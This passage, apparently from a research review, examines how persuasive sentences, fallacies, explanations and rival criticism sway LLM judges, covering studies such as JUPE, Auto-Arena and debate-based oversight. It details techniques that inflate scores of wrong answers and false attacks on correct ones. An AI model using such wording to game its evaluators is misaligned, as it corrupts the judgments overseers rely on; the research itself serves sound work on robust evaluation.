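Those 88 people chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else (p = .014). Recognising a trick may have helped them discount it. But participants had already chosen a side when they answered, so they may instead have been more willing to call the side they rejected biased.

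Noticing the manipulation made little difference to whether people found the culprit. Those who named the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. Half of the manipulated arguments supported the correct answer, so someone who rejects every side that argues manipulatively will reject many sides that are right. An LLM judge that learned to distrust any answer containing an insult would also reject correct answers.

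Among participants who explained their choice, those who relied mainly on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists could direct judges toward such evidence. Yet in manipulated debates, 69% of the people who relied on physical evidence still chose the manipulated side, so looking at the evidence did not clearly protect them. Most of these explanations came from two of the four stories, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

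### How close the debates come to disparagement

None of the four interventions was an insult, and the researchers' quality check made open abuse unlikely. An LLM judge marked each side out of five on six qualities, including respectful, non-abusive conduct. Both sides needed at least 27 points out of 30 to pass. A side with the lowest mark for conduct could score at most 26, so it would fail even with full marks for the other five qualities.

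The fallacy intervention is the most relevant. It drew on seven fallacies, and ad hominem was not among them, but three can serve as disparagement:

- A *straw man*, which the LoFa benchmark also tested, misstates what the opponent said. In the researchers' example, a lawyer says that one timestamp is uncertain, and the other side replies that the lawyer wants the jury to ignore all electronic evidence.
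- The *genetic fallacy* rejects a claim because of where it came from. One example dismisses a proposal because it originated at a rival school. This is close to ad hominem, except that the target is the origin of the claim and not necessarily the person making it.
- *Moral equivalence* treats a minor fault as if it were a serious offence, such as handing in homework a day late and cheating. Used against a rival, it turns a real but small error into a damning one.

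The other four fallacies are hasty generalisation, false dilemma, begging the question and assuming that one event caused another because it came first. These are faults in a debater's own reasoning and need not disparage anyone. The estimate of 7.1 points combines all seven fallacies, and only 76 people judged the debates that contained them. If the researchers used the fallacies equally often, about 11 people saw each one, which is far too few to show whether a straw man works better than a false dilemma or to estimate the effect of disparagement. The interval for the combined estimate, from −3.9 to 18.0, includes both no effect and a large one.

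The debates also left out one of the main defences against a straw man, which is for the opponent to reply "that is not what I argued". When the researchers rewrote one side, they kept the other side's rebuttal from the plain version, so it couldn't respond to the distortion. In a live debate, a good opponent would probably object, and the debater who distorted the argument might then lose support. The experiment shows what can happen when a distortion goes unanswered, so it is a better guide to a single critique than to a long exchange.

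Six LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, read every debate, but the study does not report a rate for them. The researchers used these models to select the material, keeping a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Because of this selection, every remaining intervention appears to sway at least one LLM judge.

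This selection affects the human results too, because participants saw only wording that had already influenced a model's judgments. Wording not selected this way might have had a smaller effect on them. The researchers had planned to compare human and LLM judges but dropped the comparison from their analysis.

The individual verdicts show that wording alone can change these models' decisions. In the story about a stolen school trophy, five of the six models picked the true culprit after reading the plain debate. In one version where the side accusing the innocent suspect used jargon, none did. Five changes at once are hard to attribute to chance, but a single change could be chance, because a model may give different verdicts on a close case each time it reads it. To measure how often such changes in wording succeed, researchers would have to keep the debates in which no verdict changed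 and ask each model for several verdicts on every debate.

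## Persuasive wording in answers marked by LLM judges

Two experiments on LLM judges avoid the selection problem in the detective-story debates. Each adds persuasive text to answers known to be right or wrong and counts every verdict, whether or not the text persuaded the judge.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

For *Can You Trick the Grader?*, researchers in South Korea had GPT-4o write solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, with deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, logic or notation. LLM judges graded each wrong solution from 0 to 5, once unchanged and once with a persuasive sentence added. The researchers had written these sentences in advance, five for each of seven persuasion techniques. The 14 judges ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o.

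The study gives success counts for four of the judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each judge graded solutions from all six benchmarks, which makes 24 tests per technique. The study's averages include only the tests in which scores rose. The last column shows the average of the published changes over all 24.

| Technique | What the added sentence does | Tests in which scores rose | Average rise in those tests | Average change in all 24 tests |
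|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Mentions the effort made and asks for fair treatment in return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | Claims that approval fits the judge's role as a logical model | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
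| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Admits possible flaws and pleads effort or difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Leaving out the tests in which scores fell makes the techniques look more effective than they were. Across all the tests, claims of majority support and appeals to pity lowered scores. Even the most effective technique, the appeal to consistency, added only about a tenth of a point out of five. GPT-4o's average score rose in 14 of its 42 tests and fell in the other 28, and the claim of majority support lowered it on every benchmark. The study concludes that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but GPT-4o was vulnerable to only some techniques.

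Larger models were not reliably more resistant to persuasive wording. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 inflated scores more often than the 8-billion-parameter version. Combining techniques also had a larger effect than using one alone. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as judge, consistency and identity together raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for consistency alone.

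The researchers did not test adding a neutral sentence, so part of any change could come from adding text of any kind. Every solution they tested was wrong, so the results can't show whether the judges became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or more lenient in general.

The same Qwen judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions, with persuasion added only to solution A. Without it, A won 36% of comparisons, B won 41% and the rest were ties. Appeals to consistency, majority, reciprocity, authority and identity each raised A's share to between 40.5% and 42%. B's share barely changed, so A's gains came mostly from a fall in ties. Appeals to pity also reduced ties, but raised B's share to 45%. Added text may therefore change close decisions, and its content may determine which solution benefits. However, a gain of five or six points is weak evidence with only 100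 questions.

The researchers then tried to protect this judge with instructions, using one benchmark. Telling it to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but did not work against identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason before grading tended to increase the score inflation, because the persuasive language often appeared in the judge's own justification.

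None of the seven techniques attacks a rival. Authority and majority add endorsements of the solution, and the other five are appeals to the judge. Pity is still relevant because it casts doubt on a solution without identifying an error. Scores fell in 17 of its 24 tests, which suggests that vague doubt can lower an answer's score. However, the doubt came from the solution's supposed author, who had no motive to invent it, and it was justified because every solution contained mistakes. A judge has less reason to believe the same remark from a competitor.

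### Explanations that support a specific answer

The sentences in that experiment could be attached to any solution, but Cai and colleagues tested explanations that were each written for a particular answer. In their benchmark, JUPE, 14 multimodal judges decide whether an answer to a question about an image is correct. The images include medical scans, charts and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini supplied 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

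The researchers kept each answer fixed and changed the text that came with it. A *plain explanation* justifies the answer in 80 to 100 words. *Reasoning* is what the model wrote while working out the answer. A *persuasive explanation* rewrites that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques. In one example, the question is which country on a chart finished with the second-lowest income per person. The plain explanation compares the ends of the lines. One persuasive version makes the same comparison but presents it as the common-sense method that everyone would accept.

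The table gives averages across the judges. A negative change in the criterion means readier acceptance.

| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in criterion | Change in discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
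| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Explanation from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plain explanations reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and persuasive ones reduced it by 12.5. Both also reduced the rejection of right answers by 10.7 points. The explanations made the judges more lenient but did not clearly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since the 95% intervals for the change in discriminability all include zero. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hid most of the increase in leniency.

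Even when judges had called a wrong answer definitely incorrect, adding a plain, reasoned or persuasive explanation led them to accept it 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% when generic filler was added.

These questions were hard for the judges, which rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. On these, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected from 84% to 77%, so knowing the answer seems to protect judges from persuasion, but not completely.

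Explanations may raise the scores of wrong answers more in ordinary use than in the main experiment, because chatbots usually combine the answer and explanation, while the experiment put them in separate fields. Six open-weight judges rated wrong answers about 0.14 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a separate explanation came with them. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 when the researchers merged the two into one response.

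### Forty-one techniques and no rival

The persuasive explanations were rewrites of reasoning that had already lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 13.8 points. The added rhetoric had no further effect on average.

Cai and colleagues also checked whether the most rhetorical techniques worked best. Three language models rated how much each explanation relied on devices such as flattery, urgency or appeals to emotion. Across the 41 techniques, the rank correlation between these ratings and the fall in rejection of wrong answers was 0.00. Threats were rated highest and lowered rejection by 15.2 points, while a technique that simply packs in information was rated lowest and lowered it by 14.4. The judges also agreed poorly about which techniques were most persuasive.

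None of the techniques targeted a competing answer, because each judge saw only one answer. Two techniques from a group called social sabotage, *rumors* and *discouragement*, sound close to disparagement. Rumors lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by about 11 points, slightly less than a plain explanation did, and discouragement lowered it by about 15. But the model writing these texts was instructed to preserve the original evidence and make readers more likely to accept the answer, so the texts argued for that answer rather than attacking another.

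### The judges that resisted

Explanations made two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, reject more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came with no explanation and 63.5% to 67.7% when they came with a plain, reasoned or persuasive one. Its criterion rose by about the same amount with generic filler, so this judge seems to respond slightly to extra text and hardly at all to what the text argues.

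GPT-5.6 Luna improved more, from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and rejected fewer right answers. Its discriminability rose by 0.50 with a plain explanation and by 0.29 with filler, so the quality of the argument can't account for all of the gain. Its resistance didn't carry over to a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, where it rejected 75.0% of wrong answers with no explanation, 70.8% with a plain one and 69.2% with a persuasive one.

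When wrong answers came with explanations, the other four proprietary judges rejected 4 to 13 points fewer of them, and the eight open-weight judges about 20 points fewer. The researchers ran the proprietary models with the least reasoning each service allowed, so more reasoning might reduce the effect. In a separate test of six open-weight judges, explanations raised ratings of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the judges reasoned before deciding.

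Cai and colleagues also tried adding a single sentence to the instructions of ten judges. With persuasive explanations and no added sentence, these judges rejected 24.4% of wrong answers and 11.3% of right ones:

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
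| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

When wrong answers came without an explanation, the same judges rejected 40.2% of them, so even the best instruction recovered less than half of the loss. Asking for caution raised the rejection rate from 25.8% to 48.5% for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by a percentage point for the smaller InternVL3.5 model.

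The two best instructions seem to have worked mainly by making judges stricter. Discriminability calculated from the average rates changed little, from 0.52 with no added sentence to 0.55 with the request for caution and 0.51 when judges first work out their own answer. Attacks push a judge towards rejection, so an instruction that makes a judge less likely to accept answers could partly correct for a misleading explanation but make an unfair critique more damaging.

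### Whether comparison makes style count for more

JUPE's judges saw one answer at a time, but an answer can directly disparage another only if the judge sees both. Comparing answers could itself make judges pay more attention to features other than correctness. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Comparative Trap*. Judges compared the two answers in each pair directly and also scored the same answers separately, in which case the higher-scoring answer won.

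They used 319 deceptive pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. One example in the paper asks for the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One answer responds in a friendly full sentence and gives 2x + 5, while the other consists only of the correct expression, 4x + 5. The researchers also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. The table shows how often the judges' choices matched the human ones:

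| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scored separately | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Every judge did worse on deceptive pairs when it compared the two answers than when it scored them separately, but four of the judges did better on ordinary pairs when comparing. A fifth, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, did worse on those too. Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers together provides useful context when both are honest attempts, but also draws attention to whichever looks better on the surface.

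They then read 100 explanations that judges gave for wrong choices in the deceptive pairs. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chose it anyway. A judge might likewise describe an insult as irrelevant and still favour the answer that contains it.

A further test suggests that comparing answers causes part of the problem. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs rose from 68% to 78% when it assessed each answer in isolation before comparing them. When it wrote similar assessments with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 69%. GPT-4o, however, was equally accurate with both methods.

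Tripathi and colleagues found a larger gap between the protocols (35% of preferences reversed against 9%). They told a model to rewrite answers in three styles and keep all facts and numbers, including mistakes. The *assertive* rewrites sounded authoritative and left no room for doubt, the *prolix* ones used technical vocabulary and complicated sentences, and the *sycophantic* ones were extremely polite and supportive.

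These three styles are very different, yet each reversed almost the same share of pairwise preferences: 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. Judges could be equally susceptible to all three, or the similarity could come from the rewriting itself. The original answers came from older models, some of them weak, and the stronger model that rewrote them, OpenAI's o3-mini, may have made the prose clearer whatever style it was asked to use. A rewrite in a neutral style would have shown how many reversals came from better writing.

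Another of their tests gives firmer evidence because a program could check whether a verdict was correct. It used 400 prompts with three formatting rules each, and the judges had to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. When both answers followed all three, judges that scored each answer separately gave identical scores to 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties.

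The researchers next made one answer break some of the rules and rewrote it assertively. In direct comparison, two large judges became much worse at choosing the answer that followed the rules, especially when the other broke only one or two. Their accuracy barely changed when they scored each answer separately, so those scores reflected the broken rules. This counts against the explanation that separate scores are less affected by distractions merely because judges give almost everything the same score.

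The researchers also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a small leaderboard to sound more assertive. The models rose sharply in the rankings when judges compared answers directly, but much less when judges scored each answer separately.

### How far the difference holds

Some of the gap between direct comparison and separate scoring may come from the wording of the judge's instructions. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight judges on the same kind of deceptive pairs. Their average accuracy in direct comparison was 54.0% with one published prompt, 61.7% with another and 67.8% with the paper's own prompt, which drew attention to factual accuracy and wordiness. That spread of almost 14 points is about as large as most of the gaps Jeong and colleagues found between the two protocols.

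Comparison may also have less of an advantage on ordinary answers than it appears to. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparison matched human scores better than absolute rating did, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration. The judges had ordered the papers about equally well under both methods but placed them differently on the scale.

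*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) may explain why small distractions have large effects in comparisons. Its two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. When they had to choose, they still picked a winner, but often a different one when the comparison was repeated. If a judge has almost no preference between two answers, a trivial difference can decide which one wins. Disparagement would then matter most when two answers are about equally good, and a test that used only clearly unequal answers could miss its effect.

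Newer judges may be harder to distract. In the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, GPT-4o lost only two points when it compared answers. Across 15 judges, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a strong preference for wordiness in cheap models and none in frontier ones. But these results concern deceptive answers and length, and a judge that resists one kind of irrelevant text may not resist another.

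Cheaper replacements for LLM judges could bring back some of the weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, and found them more biased than LLM judges from 2026. Emotional tone affected them most. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The models penalised emotional language, so an angry attack on a rival might make the attacker lose the comparison.

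### From praise to attack

These experiments show that text can change an LLM judge's verdict without making an answer more correct. Attacks on a rival answer could do the same, because in a pairwise comparison, lowering the judge's opinion of one answer has the same effect as raising its opinion of the other. A judge that favors an answer for an unsupported claim of expert approval might also mark down a rival accused of carelessness.

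But a judge may lower an answer's score for attacking a rival, as the results on emotional tone suggest. It may also give a criticism less weight because the answer making it stands to benefit. These experiments didn't test either possibility, because none of the added text mentioned a competing answer.

Like the LoFa results, JUPE suggests that polite, specific criticism of a rival would sway judges more than an insult, since added rhetoric made no difference on average. The criticism would not have to be true, since the explanations in JUPE led judges to accept many wrong answers. It would probably have to be plausible, though, because judges became much stricter when an explanation clearly belonged to another question. They might react just as badly to criticism that obviously misdescribes the rival's answer.

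## Leaderboards on which models criticise each other

In some leaderboards, unlike in those experiments, each model reads its rival's answer and then writes a criticism of it that the judge sees. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, built one to approximate Chatbot Arena's rankings without human voters. Its 15 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the best, but the study includes a version without the criticism, which makes it possible to examine what the criticism contributed.

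### A battle, turn by turn

One model, the examiner, writes a question in one of eight categories, including mathematics, coding and role-play. Two candidates, A and B, then take nine turns:

| Turn | Speaker | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Answers the question |
| 2 | B | Criticises A's answer and raises a follow-up question |
| 3 | A | Answers the follow-up |
| 4 | B | Answers the original question |
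| 5 | A | Criticises B's answer and raises a follow-up question |
| 6 | B | Answers the follow-up |
| 7 | A | Criticises B's earlier answers and raises another question |
| 8 | B | Answers it, then criticises A and raises another question |
| 9 | A | Answers it |

A random draw decides who starts. Each candidate gives three answers, makes two criticisms and asks two questions. An answer can be up to 300 words, and so can a criticism and its follow-up question combined. Tasks such as essays have slightly higher limits. A program cuts off anything longer, so a candidate can't win by attacking at greater length.

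The candidates are told that they are competing and that a committee will judge them. The instructions for the follow-up question begin "Target your opponent's weaknesses" and call for a question the opponent could fail to answer. The instructions for the criticism are to criticise the weaknesses of the opponent's response, which assumes it has some. B has to criticise in turn 2 even if A's answer is perfect, much like the critics that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for attacking correct solutions. The prompt requires answers to be accurate, but not criticisms.

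The format also has no separate turn for self-defence. If B uses turn 2 to falsely accuse A of a mistake, A must next answer B's follow-up question. A can include a denial in that answer, but this leaves fewer words for the answer itself.

The five highest-ranked models at that point, excluding the two candidates and any model from their families, then read the whole battle as judges. Each judge explains its view and votes for A, B or a tie. It then reads the other judges' verdicts and votes again, and the majority decides. The judges' instructions cover helpfulness, relevance and accuracy but not how to treat an unfair criticism. For mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but not for the other five categories, the strongest judge also writes a reference answer, which should help the judges reject false criticisms.

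### Attacks that a judge should reward

In one battle, the question was how many distinct arrangements the letters of "LETTER" have. The word has six letters, with E and T each appearing twice, so the answer is 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180. Yi-34B-Chat miscounted the repeated letters and got its factorials wrong. Claude 3 Haiku pointed out both mistakes, then asked Yi to solve the same problem for "BANANA", and Yi got the factorials wrong again.

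Haiku's criticism was substantive, but its follow-up question was arguably even better evidence. A judge that can't do the arithmetic has to take the criticism on trust, but a second failure on a similar problem gives it new evidence to examine. An insult gives the judge no such evidence. A false charge could even backfire if the accuser follows it with a question that its opponent answers correctly.

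In another battle, about an infinite series, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both started with correct answers. Judges who saw only those answers called it a tie, but judges who read the whole battle preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Zhao and colleagues think this was because GPT-4 Turbo explained the theory behind its answer more fully. If they are right, criticism mattered in this battle mainly because it prompted more explanation.

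The battles can also hide differences between models. In a role-play task, Command R+ answered in character from the start, while Claude 3 Haiku did so only after seeing its opponent do it.

Zhao and colleagues chose these battles as illustrations. They did not count how many criticisms in the full set were true, false or merely rude, and we can't infer those numbers from the LETTER example.

### How much the battles improved the ranking

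The main test of Auto-Arena was whether it ranked models in the same order as the human voters on Chatbot Arena. Zhao and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. With nine models, n(n² − 1) is 720, so ρ = 1 − Σd²/120. Working backwards from the published correlations gives the sums of squared differences:

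| Version of Auto-Arena | Correlation with human ranking | Σd² |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 91.67% | 10 |
| Without discussion among judges | 88.33% | 14 |
| Without battles | 86.67% | 16 |

Swapping two adjacent models can account for the whole effect of the battles. If the two are in the wrong order and three places apart in the human ranking, correcting their order lowers Σd² by 6. Each model met only four opponents, and the study gives no margin of error for the correlations, so a rerun might well shrink or reverse the difference. The full version later reached a correlation of 92.14% with 15 models, but Zhao and colleagues did not rerun the version without battles on those 15.

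The comparison with other leaderboards is even less reliable. The study reports 82.86% for MT-Bench on the same nine models, but no ranking of nine models without ties can produce that figure. A ranking of six can, which suggests that some models had no MT-Bench score.

Even a large gain in accuracy from adding battles would not show that criticism helps judges, because the battles also increased the number of answers the committee saw from each candidate from one to three. More answers usually make it easier to tell strong candidates from weak ones, with or without criticism. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by giving the committee the same transcripts with only the criticisms deleted. If the ranking had stayed as accurate, the extra answers would explain the gain.

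Deleting the criticisms would still not separate the effect of good criticisms from that of bad ones. Separating them would require another set of transcripts, with false or contemptuous criticisms in place of the originals, and no version of Auto-Arena included such transcripts.

Agreement with a human ranking also doesn't reliably show whether a judge rewards disparagement. Both candidates attack twice in every battle, so if a judge gives each attacker the same small bonus, the bonuses cancel. The bias affects the ranking only when one model attacks more, or more effectively, than its opponents. If the models that attack most effectively are also the best ones, as the results of Ma and colleagues hint, rewarding attacks could make the ranking look *more* accurate. But a mediocre model trained to belittle its opponents might rank much higher than it should.

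### A committee that often disagreed

Before their discussion, two randomly chosen judges agreed on who had won 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.16 between pairs of judges. After one round of discussion, agreement rose to 64% and kappa to 0.27. Pairs of one weak and one strong judge disagreed most.

Some of that disagreement probably comes from close battles, where discussion could help or hurt, since a judge could either warn the other four about a false charge or convince them that it's true. Zhao and colleagues say that judges changed their votes because they found other judges' arguments convincing. The rise in agreement doesn't show which arguments convinced them, and judges who simply followed the majority would have produced the same rise.

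### Coding attacks in transcripts

Zhao and colleagues put sample battles online, so researchers could look for disparagement in them without running a new tournament. The researchers would need to label each criticism and then check whether the labels predict the verdicts.

Part of a labelling method already exists. In their study of character attacks, Gajewska and colleagues sorted replies into rebuttals, which offer evidence against a charge; undercutters, which deny that the charge supports its conclusion; and counterattacks on the accuser's character. A human expert and two language models labelled the replies independently. The expert agreed with each model about as well as people usually agree with each other on such tasks (kappas of 0.62 and 0.63). To adapt the method for Auto-Arena, researchers would have to label attacks as well as replies and record whether each charge was true.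 Mathematics questions would be the easiest place to start.

Simply comparing the win rates of models that make many false charges with those that make few would run into the usual problem that the models also differ in quality. Auto-Arena already estimates each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry formula, and two extra terms would help:

logit P(A wins) = s_A − s_B + γ(q_A − q_B) + β(f_A − f_B)

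Here, s is a model's general strength, q is the share of its answers in this battle that are correct, and f is the number of false charges it makes. A positive β would mean a model wins more often when it makes more false charges than usual, after allowing for the quality of both sets of answers.

The term for correctness matters because false charges aren't spread evenly. A candidate whose opponent has made an obvious mistake can point it out, but one whose opponent is right still has to criticise under this format and has no real mistake to point to. False charges will therefore tend to appear in battles that the accuser deserves to lose, so without the correctness term, β could be negative even if every false charge helped. With the term, the estimate would still be weaker evidence than an experiment that edits the charges, since a model may make false charges for other reasons, such as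 misunderstanding the question. But the estimate would take little work and could show whether the experiment is worth running.

Mistakes by the judge are easier to identify when a debate has a known correct answer. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes a method for turning existing test questions into debates. One model defends the official answer, a second invents and defends a different one, and the judge doesn't know which is which. As long as the official answer is correct and unique, any win for the second model is a mistake by the judge. Researchers could read the debates the judge got wrong and see in how many it was swayed by a false criticism of the correct answer. They would also have to read the debates it got right, because a tactic that appears in most of its mistakes may be just as common there.

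Planting a fault in a debate gives still more control. *DebateFlow*, by the developer shippy, is a benchmark of four-turn debates between language models in which one side can be given a deliberate weakness: poor evidence, a dropped argument, a gap in logic or a failure to meet the burden of proof. LLM judges then predict the winner, and people can annotate the same debates. None of the four weaknesses is a false or contemptuous attack. Adding a false attack would be a small change to the software and would test whether judges penalise it as they should. One of the benchmark's scoring criteria might interfere with this test, because it rewards specific, detailed refutations, and a false attack can also be specific and detailed.

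A judge also has to track which arguments hold up as a debate goes on. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared LLM rankings of arguments with those of a formal method that scores each argument by what attacks and supports it. With plain instructions, the models did best on short arguments. They also did better on later arguments than on early ones, possibly because later arguments come with more context. Asking for reasoning and supplying examples reduced the effect of length. If leaderboard battles behave similarly, a judge may handle a late accusation better than one made in turn 2 and followed by many other arguments. The study doesn't show whether that would make the judge more or less forgiving of the accuser.

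### How LLM judges score speeches

Apart from how they treat attacks, LLM judges may differ from people in how they rate debating. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 631 opening speeches, each about 600 words long. Human expert debaters gave 152 of them, and older automated systems produced the rest, sometimes by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the researchers put the same question to 23 language models.

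Some of the models agreed with an individual human rater about as well as two human raters agreed with each other. The larger models also ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as people did, but they gave lower scores, especially to the automated speeches. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave the human experts an average score of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

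These models tell good speeches from weak ones about as well as people do (similar discriminability), but they judge weak speeches more harshly (a stricter criterion). On a leaderboard, strictness towards everyone would do little harm, because only the order counts. Strictness matters more when a judge must accept or reject a single answer, because a judge that is already harsh on text it considers weak may reject the answer after only slight criticism from a critic.

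Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches on the same topics. Five of the best-performing judges, from five model families, all rated these above the human experts' speeches. Self-preference can't explain all of these ratings, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also favoured GPT-4.1's speeches. Presentation might explain them, since the human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. When the researchers analysed the reasons Llama 3.3 gave for its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches stood out as the clearest and most coherent. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unknown whether people would also have preferred them.

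All the speeches were openings, so none replied to an opponent. The study therefore offers only indirect evidence about how a judge would score an attack: a well-organised one may benefit from its organisation as well as its content.

### How people score a debating model

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set the largest version of Llama 3.1 against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates of six turns each, including rebuttals. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. They picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

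The model won 51.2% of the verdicts and came sixth of 21 debaters on average score. If all 500 raters' verdicts counted equally, the margin of error is at least four points either way, so the verdicts are best read as a draw. The model generally scored higher than its human opponents on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

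The model sounded better than its opponents, argued about as well and won about half the time. If confidence and polish swayed many of these raters' votes, it should have won more. This fits the small effects of tone in the research on political advertising, though the model may have had weaknesses that cancelled out its polish. These raters can't be compared directly with the LLM judges that preferred GPT-4.1's speeches to those of experts, because the two studies used different models as speakers and different kinds of debate. A fair comparison would give both sets of judges the same transcripts.

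*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared human and LLM judges on debates about COVID-19. People judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, and GPT-4o, with no special instructions, judged 69.8% correctly. But LLM and human judges reached the same verdict on only 67.9% of claims when the debates were not tailored to the judge. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors would agree on about 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The actual figure is closer to that than to complete agreement, so the LLM judges and the people were often wrong about different claims. An attack that does not sway people might therefore still sway an LLM judge, so the LLM judge needs to be tested directly, even when human ratings of a debate are available.

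## Untrained debaters and critics before a weaker judge

Auto-Arena's judges were among the strongest models on its own leaderboard. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for a harder case, where the judge knows less than the debaters and can't check most of what they say. Such a judge relies on each side to expose the other's mistakes, so an unfounded attack could do more harm. Most experiments on weaker judges use ordinary language models prompted to argue or criticise, and several show how judges handle criticism they can't easily check.

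### Why a lie should lose

Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below one million. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes. Bob disputes the total, so Alice must give a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

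A lie is harder to defend than to refute in the sense that Alice needs a new false count in every round, while Bob only has to point to it.

The procedure also defeats false criticism. If Alice's counts are all true and Bob disputes one, the argument narrows to a number that Alice has right, and Bob loses. An insult doesn't dispute any count, so the judge has nothing to follow up and should ignore it.

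The mathematics shows what happens if the judge does not ignore it. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice can win on question q if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x for which the judge H sides with Alice whatever reply y Bob makes, even an insult. If a single insult turned the judge against every statement, Bob would win every debate and the verdicts would carry no information about the questions.

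Irving, Christiano and Amodei prove that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But in the proof they choose a judge to suit the problem. This judge is a program that checks steps in an argument, so disparaging a rival has no effect on it. An LLM judge has whatever weaknesses its training left it with.

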